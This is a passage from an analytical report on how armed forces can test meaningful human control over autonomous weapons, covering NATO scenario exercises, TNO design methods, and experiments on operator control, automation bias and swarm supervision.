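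Sofia and colleagues describe testing in increasingly realistic stages. Engineers test the software in simulation, then connect real hardware, then test the integrated system, and finally hold real-world trials. At each stage, they need to know which simulated failures are likely to recur outside the simulator. Combining several simulators can help, since a failure that appears in all of them is less likely to be a quirk of one. But the simulators may share a mistake. If none of them represents a particular jammer correctly, their agreement doesn't show how the vehicle will cope with it.

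A simulator can be accurate enough to answer one question but not another. Track tests might confirm that it predicts braking distance on gravel to within half a metre, but those tests would not justify using it to predict whether an operator will notice a pedestrian over a poor video link.

### How developers verify autonomous functions

The best survey evidence here is old and only partly military. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected between April and June 2019. Of 129 respondents, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, and far fewer answered the later questions. About 40% of respondents worked in the space industry and 13% in the military. Only 12% of the autonomous components they described used machine learning, so the survey probably gives a poor picture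 of how developers test machine-learning software today.

Of the 32 people who answered a question about whether they had specifically verified and validated autonomous functions, 56% said yes, 22% said no, and 22% chose "not applicable". Without the last group, the share who said yes is 72%. More than a quarter of the 32 respondents reported bugs specific to autonomous functions, which suggests that the extra checking is worthwhile.

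Simulation-based testing was the most common method of checking autonomous components, at 20%, just ahead of unit and integration testing (19%) and manual reviews (18%). The 34 respondents to that question could choose several methods, and the percentages appear to be shares of all choices, so the proportion of developers who used simulation was probably higher than 20%.

Two other findings bear more directly on military systems. Only four of the 36 respondents (11%) had verified and validated security, compared with 83% for performance. Developers reported moderate or major difficulty with human-computer interaction for only 9% of components, compared with 67% for system complexity. The 9% figure may be low partly because people were little involved, since at least half of the components ran with full computer autonomy for each kind of task.

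## Written scenarios for judging human control

Armed forces can use written scenarios to examine human control over a weapon before anyone has built the weapon or a simulator for it. A group reads a story about the weapon in use, identifies the points where someone made a choice, and debates whether that person was really in control.

The NATO research group HFM-322 developed a structured version of this exercise. The group worked under the Human Factors and Medicine panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), with members from TNO, Dstl, the Swedish defence research agency FOI, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Annex B of its report gives each scenario a storyline, a list of actors, and critical decision points, where a person's choice determines what the system may do. It also lists "titrations", as well as dimensions that help readers compare scenarios.

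The NATO group's readers change one feature of a story and ask whether their judgement about control changes with it. Suppose two experts agree that an operator with three seconds to decide has no control. If one changes their mind when the operator has ten seconds, but the other still sees no control at ten minutes, the second expert's objection isn't about time, so a faster display would not address it.

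### The tunnel robot

The tunnel robot mentioned earlier, with its claimed accuracy of 99.95%, comes from one of these scenarios. It is armed and works out of radio contact. Nobody outside can watch it or call it back, so whoever sends it in is the last person who can limit what it does.

Boardman and McNeish call this prior control, and say it has to account for moral, ethical and legal contingencies in advance. In a tunnel, these might include families sheltering from bombardment, a wounded fighter or someone trying to surrender. The commander needs a rule for each, and the robot must recognise when the rule applies. If the robot can't tell a raised weapon from raised hands, ordering it to spare people who surrender gives the commander no control over what happens to them.

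The claimed accuracy of 99.95% still leaves a substantial risk of error. If the robot classifies 200 objects per mission and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 10% on one mission (1 − 0.9995<sup>200</sup>) and 63% over ten. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors the robot makes. In a tunnel system where one person in 2,000 is a civilian, a program that labelled everybody a fighter would be 99.95% accurate and would misidentify every civilian.

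Limits on area are also harder to enforce underground. Satellite navigation doesn't work there, so the robot has to estimate its own position, and an error of a few metres could put it in the wrong passage.

Readers could vary this story in several ways. They might remove the gun, add a thin cable that carries video out but no commands in, or require the robot to return to the entrance for permission before it fires. At walking pace, the round trip from 300 metres inside would take about seven minutes, and the target might well be gone by then. A reader who accepts the robot only if it must return for permission wants a person to approve each attack. A reader who accepts it once the tunnel is known to be empty of civilians mainly cares about what the commander knows beforehand. Designers would have to meet these two demands in quite different ways.

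### The driver with a score of 61%

In another scenario, a system defending a base gives each approaching vehicle a threat score. It fires by itself if the score is above 70% and leaves the decision to a lookout if the score is between 5% and 70%. A civilian's vehicle scores 61% when it is three seconds away. The lookout confirms the threat, and the system fires, killing the driver.

The records of this engagement would show that a person approved the shot, but the lookout's confirmation is only one of the scenario's 17 critical decision points. Working backwards from the shot shows that the confirmation could achieve little.

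The lookout had three seconds before the vehicle arrived. In the time budget for interceptor missiles described earlier, the operator needed three seconds to understand an object and one more to decide. A lookout working at that speed would still be deciding when the vehicle arrived, and the quickest answer available is to agree with the machine.

The warning could perhaps have come earlier. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers about 42 metres in three seconds. To give the lookout 12 seconds, the system would have to raise the alert at about 167 metres, which its sensors or the road may not allow. The people who chose the sensors and laid out the approach to the base therefore affected the lookout's control, possibly without thinking of their choices as decisions about weapons.

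Somebody also chose the 5% and 70% thresholds. If the score had been 71%, the system would have fired without human approval. The commander who accepted the thresholds, or the engineer who proposed them, had more influence than the lookout over which drivers would live.

The group's titrations for this story include the lookout's training and experience and the effect of the weapon. A weapon that stopped the vehicle without killing the driver would make the same mistake far less serious, but it would not give the lookout any more control, since they would have the same three seconds and the same score. It is useful to judge severity and control separately, because a group may call a system "controllable" when they mean that they would accept its errors.

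*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* relates control to several neighbouring ideas, including ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. The lookout had the authority to stop the shot and would probably have to answer for it afterwards, but lacked the ability to judge the vehicle in time.

### What a score of 61% means

A threat score is well calibrated if it matches the actual frequencies. Among vehicles that receive a score of 61%, for example, 61 in 100 are attackers and 39 are harmless. Even if the calibration is perfect, the lookout cannot tell from the score which vehicles are harmless.

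The lookout improves on the machine only by noticing something the machine has missed, such as a child in the passenger seat. Suppose lookouts confirm 90% of the attackers but also 30% of the harmless vehicles. The table compares them with lookouts who confirm everything.

| Per 100 vehicles with a score of 61% | Harmless vehicles fired on | Attackers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout confirms everything | 39 | 0 |
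| Lookout confirms 90% of attackers and 30% of harmless vehicles | about 12 | about 6 |
| Lookout refuses everything | 0 | 61 |

Only an experiment can show which row is closest to the truth for lookouts with three seconds.

The thresholds also contain a moral judgement. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is an attacker, *A* the harm of letting an attacker through, and *C* the harm of killing a harmless driver. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire only if

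p × A > (1 − p) × C

At a threshold of 70%, *C* can therefore be at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times *A*. A commander who thought it ten times as bad to kill a harmless driver would need a threshold of about 91%. Whatever the ratio, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 39% chance that the system is wrong plainly leaves doubt.

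Calibration can also break down when the system moves. Suppose its developers calibrated the score on test data in which half the vehicles were attackers, but at the base only one vehicle in 100 is. If attackers and harmless vehicles otherwise look the same as they did in testing, Bayes' rule gives

(0.61/0.39) × (1/99) = 0.0158

as the odds that a vehicle with a score of 61% is an attacker. The probability is about 1.6%, so roughly 98 of every 100 such vehicles are harmless. At a score of 70% it is only 2.3%, and there the system fires by itself. This is the label shift described earlier, and it could turn a reasonable-looking threshold into a disastrous one. No lookout could detect it from a single number on a screen.

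### Finding the people who decided

To sort so many decisions, analysts can borrow a framework by Verdiesen, de Sio and Dignum, which Boardman and McNeish regard as perhaps the most comprehensive in the literature. It divides oversight into three layers (governance, the people and organisation around a system, and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). Applied to the base-defence story, the nine boxes might contain these questions:

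| | Before deployment | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Did the legal review consider a three-second decision? | Do the rules of engagement let a lookout confirm on the score alone? | Who can suspend the automatic mode at every base? |
| People and organisation | Who decided how long to train lookouts? | Does anyone check on a tired lookout? | Does the inquiry look past the lookout? |
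| Engineering | Who set the thresholds, and on what data? | What does the display show besides the score? | Who recalibrates the score, and who approves the change? |

Several people in this table would never appear in a test of the weapon. For example, the official who shortened a training course to save money may not know the system exists.

The last column is easy to neglect because the driver is already dead. But if the inquiry finds only that a lookout made a mistake, the army may retrain or punish the lookout without changing the thresholds, and the next lookout would have the same three seconds.

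The group's remaining scenario concerns intelligence fusion, in which software combines information from several sources into one picture. Control can fail here long before anyone considers an attack. Suppose that officers give a building a 10% chance of being a headquarters, and that each of two reports multiplies the odds by four. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 64%. If both came from the same informant, it should rise only to 31%. A commander who sees only the fused figure cannot tell the two cases apart, and could choose wrongly even with plenty of time to decide. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, a symposium summary, treats human control as essential to interpreting data as well as to coordinating military effects.

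### What a discussion can produce

Written scenarios are useful for producing requirements. The NATO group's sample requirement that a person have "[sufficient time]" is hard to fill in for weapons in general, but much easier for a lookout and a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. After reading the scenario, a project team could require that the system raise its alert at least 12 seconds before a vehicle arrives, that the display show what the score is based on, and that anyone who changes a threshold record a reason. The team would still need data to justify the 12 seconds.

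Written scenarios also reveal disagreements that a general phrase conceals. A legal adviser and an engineer may both support "meaningful human control" but disagree about whether the lookout in a scenario had it. In a naval example from Van Diggelen, a TNO researcher, a ship detects small craft moving towards it while a small aircraft approaches. Some of the craft are probably fishing boats and one is probably a fast attack boat. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (Van Diggelen, 2019) sets out two opposing responses to such situations. One is that the battle is too fast for people, so navies need autonomous AI. The other is that people must control each attack, which only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee. Both have risks in this example, since a crew that approves every shot may be too slow and a system that fires without approval may sink a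 fishing boat.

The conclusions depend heavily on who takes part and which scenarios they read. Authors tend to write scenarios in which control fails, because people have little to discuss when everything works. Even a large set of scenarios therefore can't show how often control fails in practice.

Hindsight is another problem. Readers know that the driver was harmless, but the lookout did not, and readers have an hour to consider a decision the lookout made in three seconds. An organiser could check for this by giving half the group a version in which the driver turns out to be an attacker. The lookout has the same information, time and options in both versions, so the judgement about control should be the same. If readers find that the lookout had control only when the driver was an attacker, they are judging the outcome.

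Discussing a scenario does not measure performance. A panel can agree that three seconds is too short, and may well be right, without having timed anyone. Panels are probably least reliable on questions such as whether twice as much training would help, because the answer depends on facts about human attention that the participants cannot observe.

### TNO's design method

Van Diggelen and other researchers at TNO later developed fuller methods for analysing, designing and evaluating teams of people and machines, set out in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). The methods rest on three principles. Human control should guide every phase of the work. It concerns the whole arrangement of people, machines, interactions and surroundings. It extends over time, so it includes what several people do in advance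 as well as what an operator does at the moment of action.

A design team that followed these principles would first ask who has a stake in the base's defence, including drivers on the road, and what they value. It would then compare ways to divide the work. TNO does this with "team design patterns", reusable descriptions of how people and machines can share a task. A pattern leaves out most of the detail so that people can compare the main options before paying to build one.

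The table shows how designers might apply the idea to the base-defence system. Its four patterns are illustrations and do not come from TNO's own collection.

| Pattern | What happens at a score of 61% | What testers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A person confirms each shot | The lookout says yes or no within three seconds | Share of harmless vehicles that lookouts confirm |
| A person sets limits in advance | The system applies limits that an officer set for that night | Whether the officer can predict which vehicles the system will attack |
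| The machine buys time | Lights and a barrier warn the driver, and the lookout watches the response | Seconds gained, and share of harmless drivers who stop |
| The machine asks only if time allows | The lookout decides if ten seconds remain, otherwise the system holds fire | Share of attackers who get through because of the rule |

The third pattern looks most promising for the driver in the story, because it gives the lookout new information as well as time. A harmless driver will usually brake at a barrier. But a frightened one may accelerate, and an attacker who knows the procedure may slow down, so this pattern also needs testing. The fourth pattern protects harmless drivers at some risk to the base, and a commander would have to accept that risk openly.

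The case study in the 2023 chapter applies some of these methods to a military search and rescue task with robots and soldiers, in order to envision how such a team might work. It is reasonable evidence that designers can use the methods on a realistic task, but it doesn't show that teams designed this way keep better control than others. To find out, researchers would need two groups to design a system for the same task, one with TNO's methods and one without, and then test operators on both systems.

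TNO's researchers are modest about their progress. A summary of the chapter on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website describes the research as a first step towards detailed standards. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) says it is still unclear how to turn the principle into concrete, verifiable requirements. It argues that research has relied mainly on philosophy, AI and law, and made too little use of human factors and the related field of cognitive engineering. This seems right for the lookout. Philosophers can explain why an uninformed confirmation doesn't count as control, but psychologists are more likely to know how to test what a lookout notices in three seconds.

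### The follow-up group's report

A second NATO group, HFM-330, continued this work for four years. NATO STO published the group's findings in December 2025 as *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, and GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* dates the release to 14 January 2026. The scenarios it summarises include the armed robot in the tunnel.

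The group found broad agreement that people must keep meaningful control on future battlefields, but views differed on what that involves in practice. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, which draws on NATO's press release, the group concluded that control belongs to a complex system of people and technology and is not a simple attribute of a machine. This supports reading the base-defence story backwards, because nobody could find the loss of control by inspecting the gun or questioning the lookout alone.

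NATO STO classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several), and whether it is direct or indirect. The tunnel robot is a clear case of control beforehand. In the base-defence system, several people who had acted earlier held most of the effective control, although the system looks as if one person controls it in real time. A project team that classified that system only by its screen and button would probably spend its test budget on the wrong people.

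The report also distinguishes three generations of AI: planning and search programs, deep learning, and generative AI such as chatbots. What a scenario needs to include depends partly on the generation. A deep-learning system may give the vehicle a score of 61% without any reasons, while a generative system could add a fluent explanation that has little to do with the score. A lookout might find that explanation convincing, so it would be worth adding a titration with and without the explanation.

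The European Union has also started to use written cases. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes a narrative about a drone with an autonomous weapon capability and examines the impact of AI at each level of the surrounding organisation. Both bodies therefore study the organisation as well as the operator.

### A demonstrator for air combat

Wolfgang Koch, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, has described a different approach for the Future Combat Air System, a joint programme of France, Germany and Spain. In his Ethical AI Demonstrator, soldiers use software that looks for targets such as air-defence systems in sensor images, and they experience first-hand the ethical problems of relying on it.

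A demonstrator can reveal problems that readers of a written scenario are likely to miss. If the scenario says that the lookout "checks the image", everyone will imagine a clear one, whereas a soldier at a console discovers that the image is small and grainy and that the marker drawn around the suspected launcher covers the detail they need. Designers can then change the marker, or add a way to enlarge the image and watch whether the soldier uses it.

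A software demonstrator is harder to change than a written scenario. Workshop participants can move a decision from a pilot to a lawyer in one sentence, or add a column of refugees to the scene, while programmers might need weeks to build either change. A demonstrator also tends to direct attention back to the person at the screen, so viewers may overlook the people who set the thresholds. The two methods work best in sequence, with discussion first to decide what is worth building.

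If researchers watch a few soldiers use a demonstrator and see them do better with a new display, the display may have helped, or the soldiers may simply have become used to the task. To find out which, researchers need to run an experiment in which they decide in advance what to vary and what to measure, and assign people to the conditions at random.

### From a story to an experiment

The titrations in the base-defence scenario already provide much of an experimental design. Combining their four lengths of training, four levels of experience and two weapon effects gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 conditions. Testing 12 different operators in each condition would require 384 people.

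Each condition on its own would provide very little evidence. If none of the 12 operators in a condition wrongly confirmed a harmless vehicle, the true error rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The design is better suited to comparing larger groups, such as all 192 operators with one weapon effect and the 192 with the other, whatever their training. The table assumes that each operator makes one decision about a harmless vehicle and that error rates are near 50%.

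| Comparison | Operators on each side | Difference that the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon effect with the other | 192 | about 14 percentage points |
| One length of training with another | 96 | about 20 points |
| One single condition with another | 12 | about 57 points |

Training would be the main expense. If the four courses lasted an hour, a day, a week and four weeks, the 384 operators would spend about 2,500 working days in training, and the four-week course would account for more than three-quarters of them. Researchers also can't assign experience at random. People who have served for ten years are older than recruits and have chosen to stay in the army, so a difference between the two groups might have a cause other than experience.

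There are several ways to make the study cheaper:

- Each operator could face both weapon effects, half of them in one order and half in the other. That cuts the number of people to 192 and removes differences between individuals from the comparison. It may fail if people work out what the researchers are testing.
- Researchers could run only 16 of the 32 conditions, and pair each combination of training and experience with just one weapon effect, in a chequerboard pattern. This also needs 192 people. But if training helps recruits more than veterans, part of that effect may look like an effect of the weapon.
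- They could test only the shortest and longest courses and the least and most experienced operators. This leaves eight conditions and 96 people, though it can't show whether most of the benefit of four weeks comes in the first one.

The most effective way to reduce the number of operators is to have each one make more decisions. Suppose that 96 operators each judge 20 harmless vehicles, and that decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,920 decisions then provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. A comparison between the two weapon effects, with 48 operators on each side, could detect a difference of about 14 points, as the full design could with four times as many people.

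The 20 harmless vehicles must be mixed with attackers, or an operator who refused every request would get a perfect result. For a displayed score of 61% to match the actual share of attackers, each operator would have to see about 31 attackers along with the 20 harmless vehicles.

All of these designs keep the time limit at three seconds, which is the most doubtful feature of the story. If nobody can judge a vehicle in that time, every group will do badly, and the researchers may conclude that training makes no difference when it would have helped people who had ten seconds. They should run a small pilot study first. Twenty operators could each judge vehicles with time limits of 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds, in a random order. If accuracy rises steeply between 6 and 12 seconds, the main study should use a time in that range, and the designers would have some evidence for their requirement that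 the alert come 12 seconds before arrival.

The pilot could also include runs in which operators see the vehicle but no score. If they wrongly confirm more harmless vehicles when the score is visible, that would suggest automation bias.

Like other tests with planted errors, even a good version of this study would put operators on their guard, because three in five vehicles on their screen would be attackers. A real lookout may watch harmless traffic for months before the system flags a single car for a decision.

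## Experiments with human operators

Experiments can measure things that a panel of readers can only estimate, such as how often people step in when a machine goes too far. Few experiments score human control directly. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a laboratory test that can measure the degree of human control, but gives no task, participants or results. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, by TNO researchers van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), treats control as depending on how people and software agents work together. It proposes three team designs that such a test might compare. The agent explains its reasoning in all three, but its level of autonomy differs.

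### Agreeing on a score

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports a discussion among five experts about how an experiment should measure control when a robot makes routine decisions itself and hands morally sensitive ones to a person. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and TNO, gave the experts six deliberately provocative statements to discuss.

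The experts disliked having a pass mark. They wanted designers to aim for the highest possible score, because the scores rest partly on subjective ratings. Without a pass mark, it is harder for a tester to decide whether to accept or reject a weapon, and NATO's bracketed requirements assume that someone can fill in a number. The experts also felt that a person who misses a problem because they are overloaded lacks control, even if they know what is at stake.

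Two of the studies treated missed interventions as much more serious than needless ones. That is reasonable when overruling a robot delays it by a minute. In base defence, each needless abort may let an attacker through, so testers need to count both kinds of error.

The experts added that an outcome alone does not show whether a person was in control, since someone in full control can still make a mistake. The method that came out of the discussion therefore combines measures of performance, tests of understanding and questionnaires with interviews about why people acted as they did.

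### The firefighting experiment

In the doctoral dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) tested 72 people from the university and the researchers' personal contacts with a version of this method. Each person supervised a simulated robot that searched 14 offices for victims and fires, in two tasks of up to 15 minutes. Decisions included whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person. The robot calculated a moral sensitivity between 0 and 6 for each decision, using four formulas, one for each type of decision, that Verhagen had fitted to ratings from a survey of 54 people.

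The robot kept a decision if its sensitivity was low and passed it to the person if it was high. Everyone worked with two versions. The cautious robot passed on every decision above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. Participants could take any decision back or return it to the robot. The control score had five parts:

| Part of the score | How Verhagen measured it |
|---|---|
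| Exercise of control | Seven questions on matters such as time pressure and comfort with decisions |
| Involvement | Quiz about the fire and the victims, during two pauses |
| Understanding of the robot | Quiz about the robot's behaviour, in the same pauses |
| Interaction | Share of decisions that the person took over or left alone, as a rule set in advance required |
| Moral responsibility | Two questions about how responsible the person held themselves and the robot |

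Verhagen rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1 and took the lowest value as the person's score. Someone with 0.9 on four parts and 0.45 on the fifth scores 0.45 overall. This fits the earlier argument that every condition for control has to hold in the same engagement.

The average score was 50.6% with the cautious robot and 46.9% with the autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. The score is the lowest of five measures, not the share of decisions under control, and random error in the measures pulls it down. If a person's true level were 60% on all five, and each measure had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest would average about 48%. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for judging one on its own.

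The scoring rule favours the cautious robot. A participant who never intervened got full marks for interaction with the cautious robot, but with the autonomous robot, not intervening counted as a miss whenever a decision's sensitivity was between 4.2 and 5.0. Interaction was the weakest part of the score in 19% of cases with the autonomous robot and about 1% with the cautious one, so some of the gap between the robots' scores comes from this rule.

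Participants took over only 27% of the decisions in that range, though individuals varied widely. The 4.2 mark is where survey respondents would, on average, start to feel uncomfortable about leaving a decision to the robot. A miss in this experiment therefore means that a participant left a sensitive decision to a competent robot, not that they overlooked a wrong one. Some participants may have had good reason to trust the robot.

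More worryingly, 34 of the 72 participants noticed no difference between the two robots, although one passed 71% of its decisions to the human and the other 19%. People who don't notice which decisions a machine keeps will find it hard to take one back. Participants rated the robots' competence almost equally, at 5.9 and 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 7, but rated the cautious robot as more ethical and sincere.

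### What explanations changed

The questionnaires and the participants' behaviour gave consistent results about autonomy but not about explanations. With the autonomous robot, participants reported less agreement about who should decide, and they overruled it more often. Verhagen also divided the participants into three groups. One saw no extra information, one saw a chart of the features that made a decision sensitive, and one saw the possible consequences of each option.

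Seeing consequences was expected to increase control, but it had no detectable effect on the control score or on trust. However, participants who saw consequences overruled the robot more often than the other two groups, and with the autonomous robot the difference grew as decisions became more sensitive. Their questionnaire answers about agreement showed no such difference, so a tester who relied on questionnaires would have missed the effect.

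The effect is small, with an association between explanation and intervention of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. That analysis treated roughly 1,900 decisions as independent, although they came from 72 people. A separate analysis that allowed for this also found the difference, which makes it more credible. It is unknown whether the extra interventions helped, because most participants rescued every victim regardless of what they saw.

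Ratings can also depend on whether people use a machine or only watch it. Verhagen built a system in which a firefighting robot proposes three destinations, explains them and drives to the one its operator picks. Four people who tried it in person liked it. Another 26, who watched videos, rated it worse than ordinary remote control on workload, situation awareness and usability. The first group was very small and gave its views in interviews, so it is impossible to tell which verdict is right. Armed forces that ask officers to judge a display from a recorded demonstration should still expect some answers to change once the officers use it.

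### One person and many vehicles

A supervisor's attention limits how many vehicles they can control. Suppose each vehicle asks for help at random, on average once every two minutes, and each request takes 20 seconds to handle. Six vehicles would then take up all of the supervisor's time, but the delays become serious sooner:

| Vehicles | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor turns to a request |
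|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | grows without limit |

If a vehicle can safely wait only 15 seconds for the supervisor, supervision starts to fail at four vehicles, even though the supervisor is still idle a third of the time. An average workload rating would not reveal this problem.

Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that in older experiments, too, workload rose with the number of ground robots and overall performance often fell. Her own later study, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), had a more encouraging result. In field exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at US Army urban training sites, one trained commander directed a mixed swarm of robots, which numbered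 more than 100 in the final exercise.

The commanders picked a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, much as a quarterback does in American football, rather than steering individual vehicles, according to engineers.scot (2024). Every 10 minutes they reported their workload, stress and fatigue, and in the final exercise the researchers added physiological measures. Adams, quoted in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, said that estimated workload often rose above the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult temperatures and winds.

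Plays explain much of the difference from the older results. If one play directs 20 vehicles, the commander of a swarm of 100 has to attend to five groups instead of 100 machines. The commander then controls the groups, so a completed mission does not show that they could have stopped a particular vehicle in time.

The short overloads matter more for armed vehicles than the mission results suggest. If overloads lasted three minutes and occurred four times an hour, the commander would be overloaded 20% of the time. An event that required an abort would then have at least a 20% chance of happening during an overload, and probably a higher one, because difficult events cause overloads. A three-minute overload can also begin and end between workload reports made 10 minutes apart, which is a good reason to measure workload continuously.

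When several people share several drones, measures of each individual operator can miss a failure. Suppose two operators share ten drones, and each believes that the other is watching the seventh. Both may report a comfortable workload and answer every question about their own drones correctly. In *Team Metrics*, van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness across the whole group of people and machines, but they give no experimental numbers. In the drone example, a tester could freeze the exercise and ask both operators who is responsible for each drone.

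### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its bad advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Verhagen describes an earlier field trial in which operators briefly tried a robot's semi-autonomous mode and then went back to steering the robot themselves. The researchers who ran the trial thought the robot's opaque behaviour had reduced trust.

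A single experiment can measure both tendencies if people answer before and after they receive advice. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used this design in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. Respondents did a target identification task, received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the description of that source's testing and training inspired high or low confidence. A control group received no recommendation.

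People rely too much on an adviser when they drop a correct answer for a wrong recommendation, and too little when they keep a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation. Comparison with the human analyst shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to any adviser, and the control group shows how often they change their minds unprompted.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with somewhat more tended to over-rely on it. This tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore increase automation bias, although the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

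In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in the same experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They reasoned that officers might over-rely on AI, because war rewards speed and few officers know AI's technical limits, or that military training might make them more careful. The cadets were less prone to bias and better calibrated, meaning that their trust matched the quality of the advice more closely.

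Training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy also selected its cadets, so they may have differed from the public before any training. They also answered about two years or more after the public did, when young people in general had probably used AI more. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey. An experiment could separate the effect of training from that of selection by randomly assigning half of a year's intake to take an AI course before the test and the other half to take it afterwards.

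The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for anyone to grow complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This supports the earlier concern that operators may miss a larger share of errors as machines improve.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave people much longer with their adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a realistic command-and-control simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human assistant. The cadets then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers,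 which would kill about 4 million.

After giving a first answer, each cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a person. The adviser then recommended the opposite, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended up with their first answer.

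The robot and the person appeared about equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%, but the groups were small, and the results are compatible with the robot's share being anywhere from about 25 points lower than the person's to 27 points higher. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma had no correct answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily an error. But the advice added no new facts, and many cadets changed their answers to match the latest recommendation. Tossell and colleagues suggest that designers present competing values together, and testers could check whether this makes judgements more stable.

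### The measures the Pentagon recommends

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends going beyond questionnaires and measuring situation awareness at three levels: what people perceive, what they understand and what they expect to happen next. A base-defence operator might see an aircraft, recognise it as a friendly helicopter and predict that it will enter the firing sector in 20 seconds. The guidebook also says testers should examine whether everyone knows who has authority, how control passes between person and machine, and whether information arrives in time. It recommends repeating these tests with operators under different levels of stress, workload and fatigue.

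The focus of testing depends on the person's role. If a person approves each action, testers focus on whether the display supports an informed decision. If a person supervises and can step in, they check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. If the system acts without approval or supervision, they check that it stays within what the commander intended.

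This is a sensible list of things to measure, but it has no pass marks. The guidebook describes the available measures as immature and says that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex setting. It adds that current assessments rely on single-use test cases and don't establish how to measure a team's effectiveness. It also doesn't cover decision aids that do not act physically, so testers need other guidance for software that only recommends targets, the kind of system Kahn and colleagues had in mind.

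### From the laboratory to combat

Each of the main experiments differs from combat in its own way:

| Study | Participants | Time with the system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhagen | 72 people, nearly all under 35 | Two tasks of up to 15 minutes | Simulated fire, no trained operators |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | About 12 minutes for the cadets | A wrong answer had no consequences |
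| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | Three months | A hypothetical dilemma with no correct answer |
| Adams and colleagues | Trained swarm commanders | Field exercises | Mission success, not timely aborts |

None of these experiments measured how often trained operators stop a rare machine error in time, which is the number a commander most needs. Operators may perform better or worse in combat than in the laboratory. Fear and exhaustion may narrow an operator's attention, but one who knows that a mistake could kill a friendly crew may check more carefully than a student in a simulation. The guidebook warns that its methods assume predictable human responses, which may not hold under stress.

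Comparisons between designs probably carry over to soldiers better than error rates do. If one display halves the errors that cadets miss, it will probably help soldiers too, even if soldiers miss more errors with both displays. Such comparisons can fail to carry over when time limits differ, since reading about the consequences of each option may help a person who has a minute but harm one who has three seconds. Verhagen found a related drawback to involving people more. Exercise of control, which includes time pressure, was the weakest part of the score in 26% of cases with the cautious robot and 12% with the autonomous one.

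Researchers can address the problem of frequent errors by designing experiments in which errors are rare. Suppose 200 operators each check 400 recommendations in two hours, or one every 18 seconds. Half the operators get one error in every 20 recommendations, including the last, while the other half get only the last error. The researchers compare how many people in each group catch that last error. With 100 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. The experiment would take 400 hours of operators' time and yield only 200 useful observations. A two-hour session is also still much shorter than months of quiet duty.

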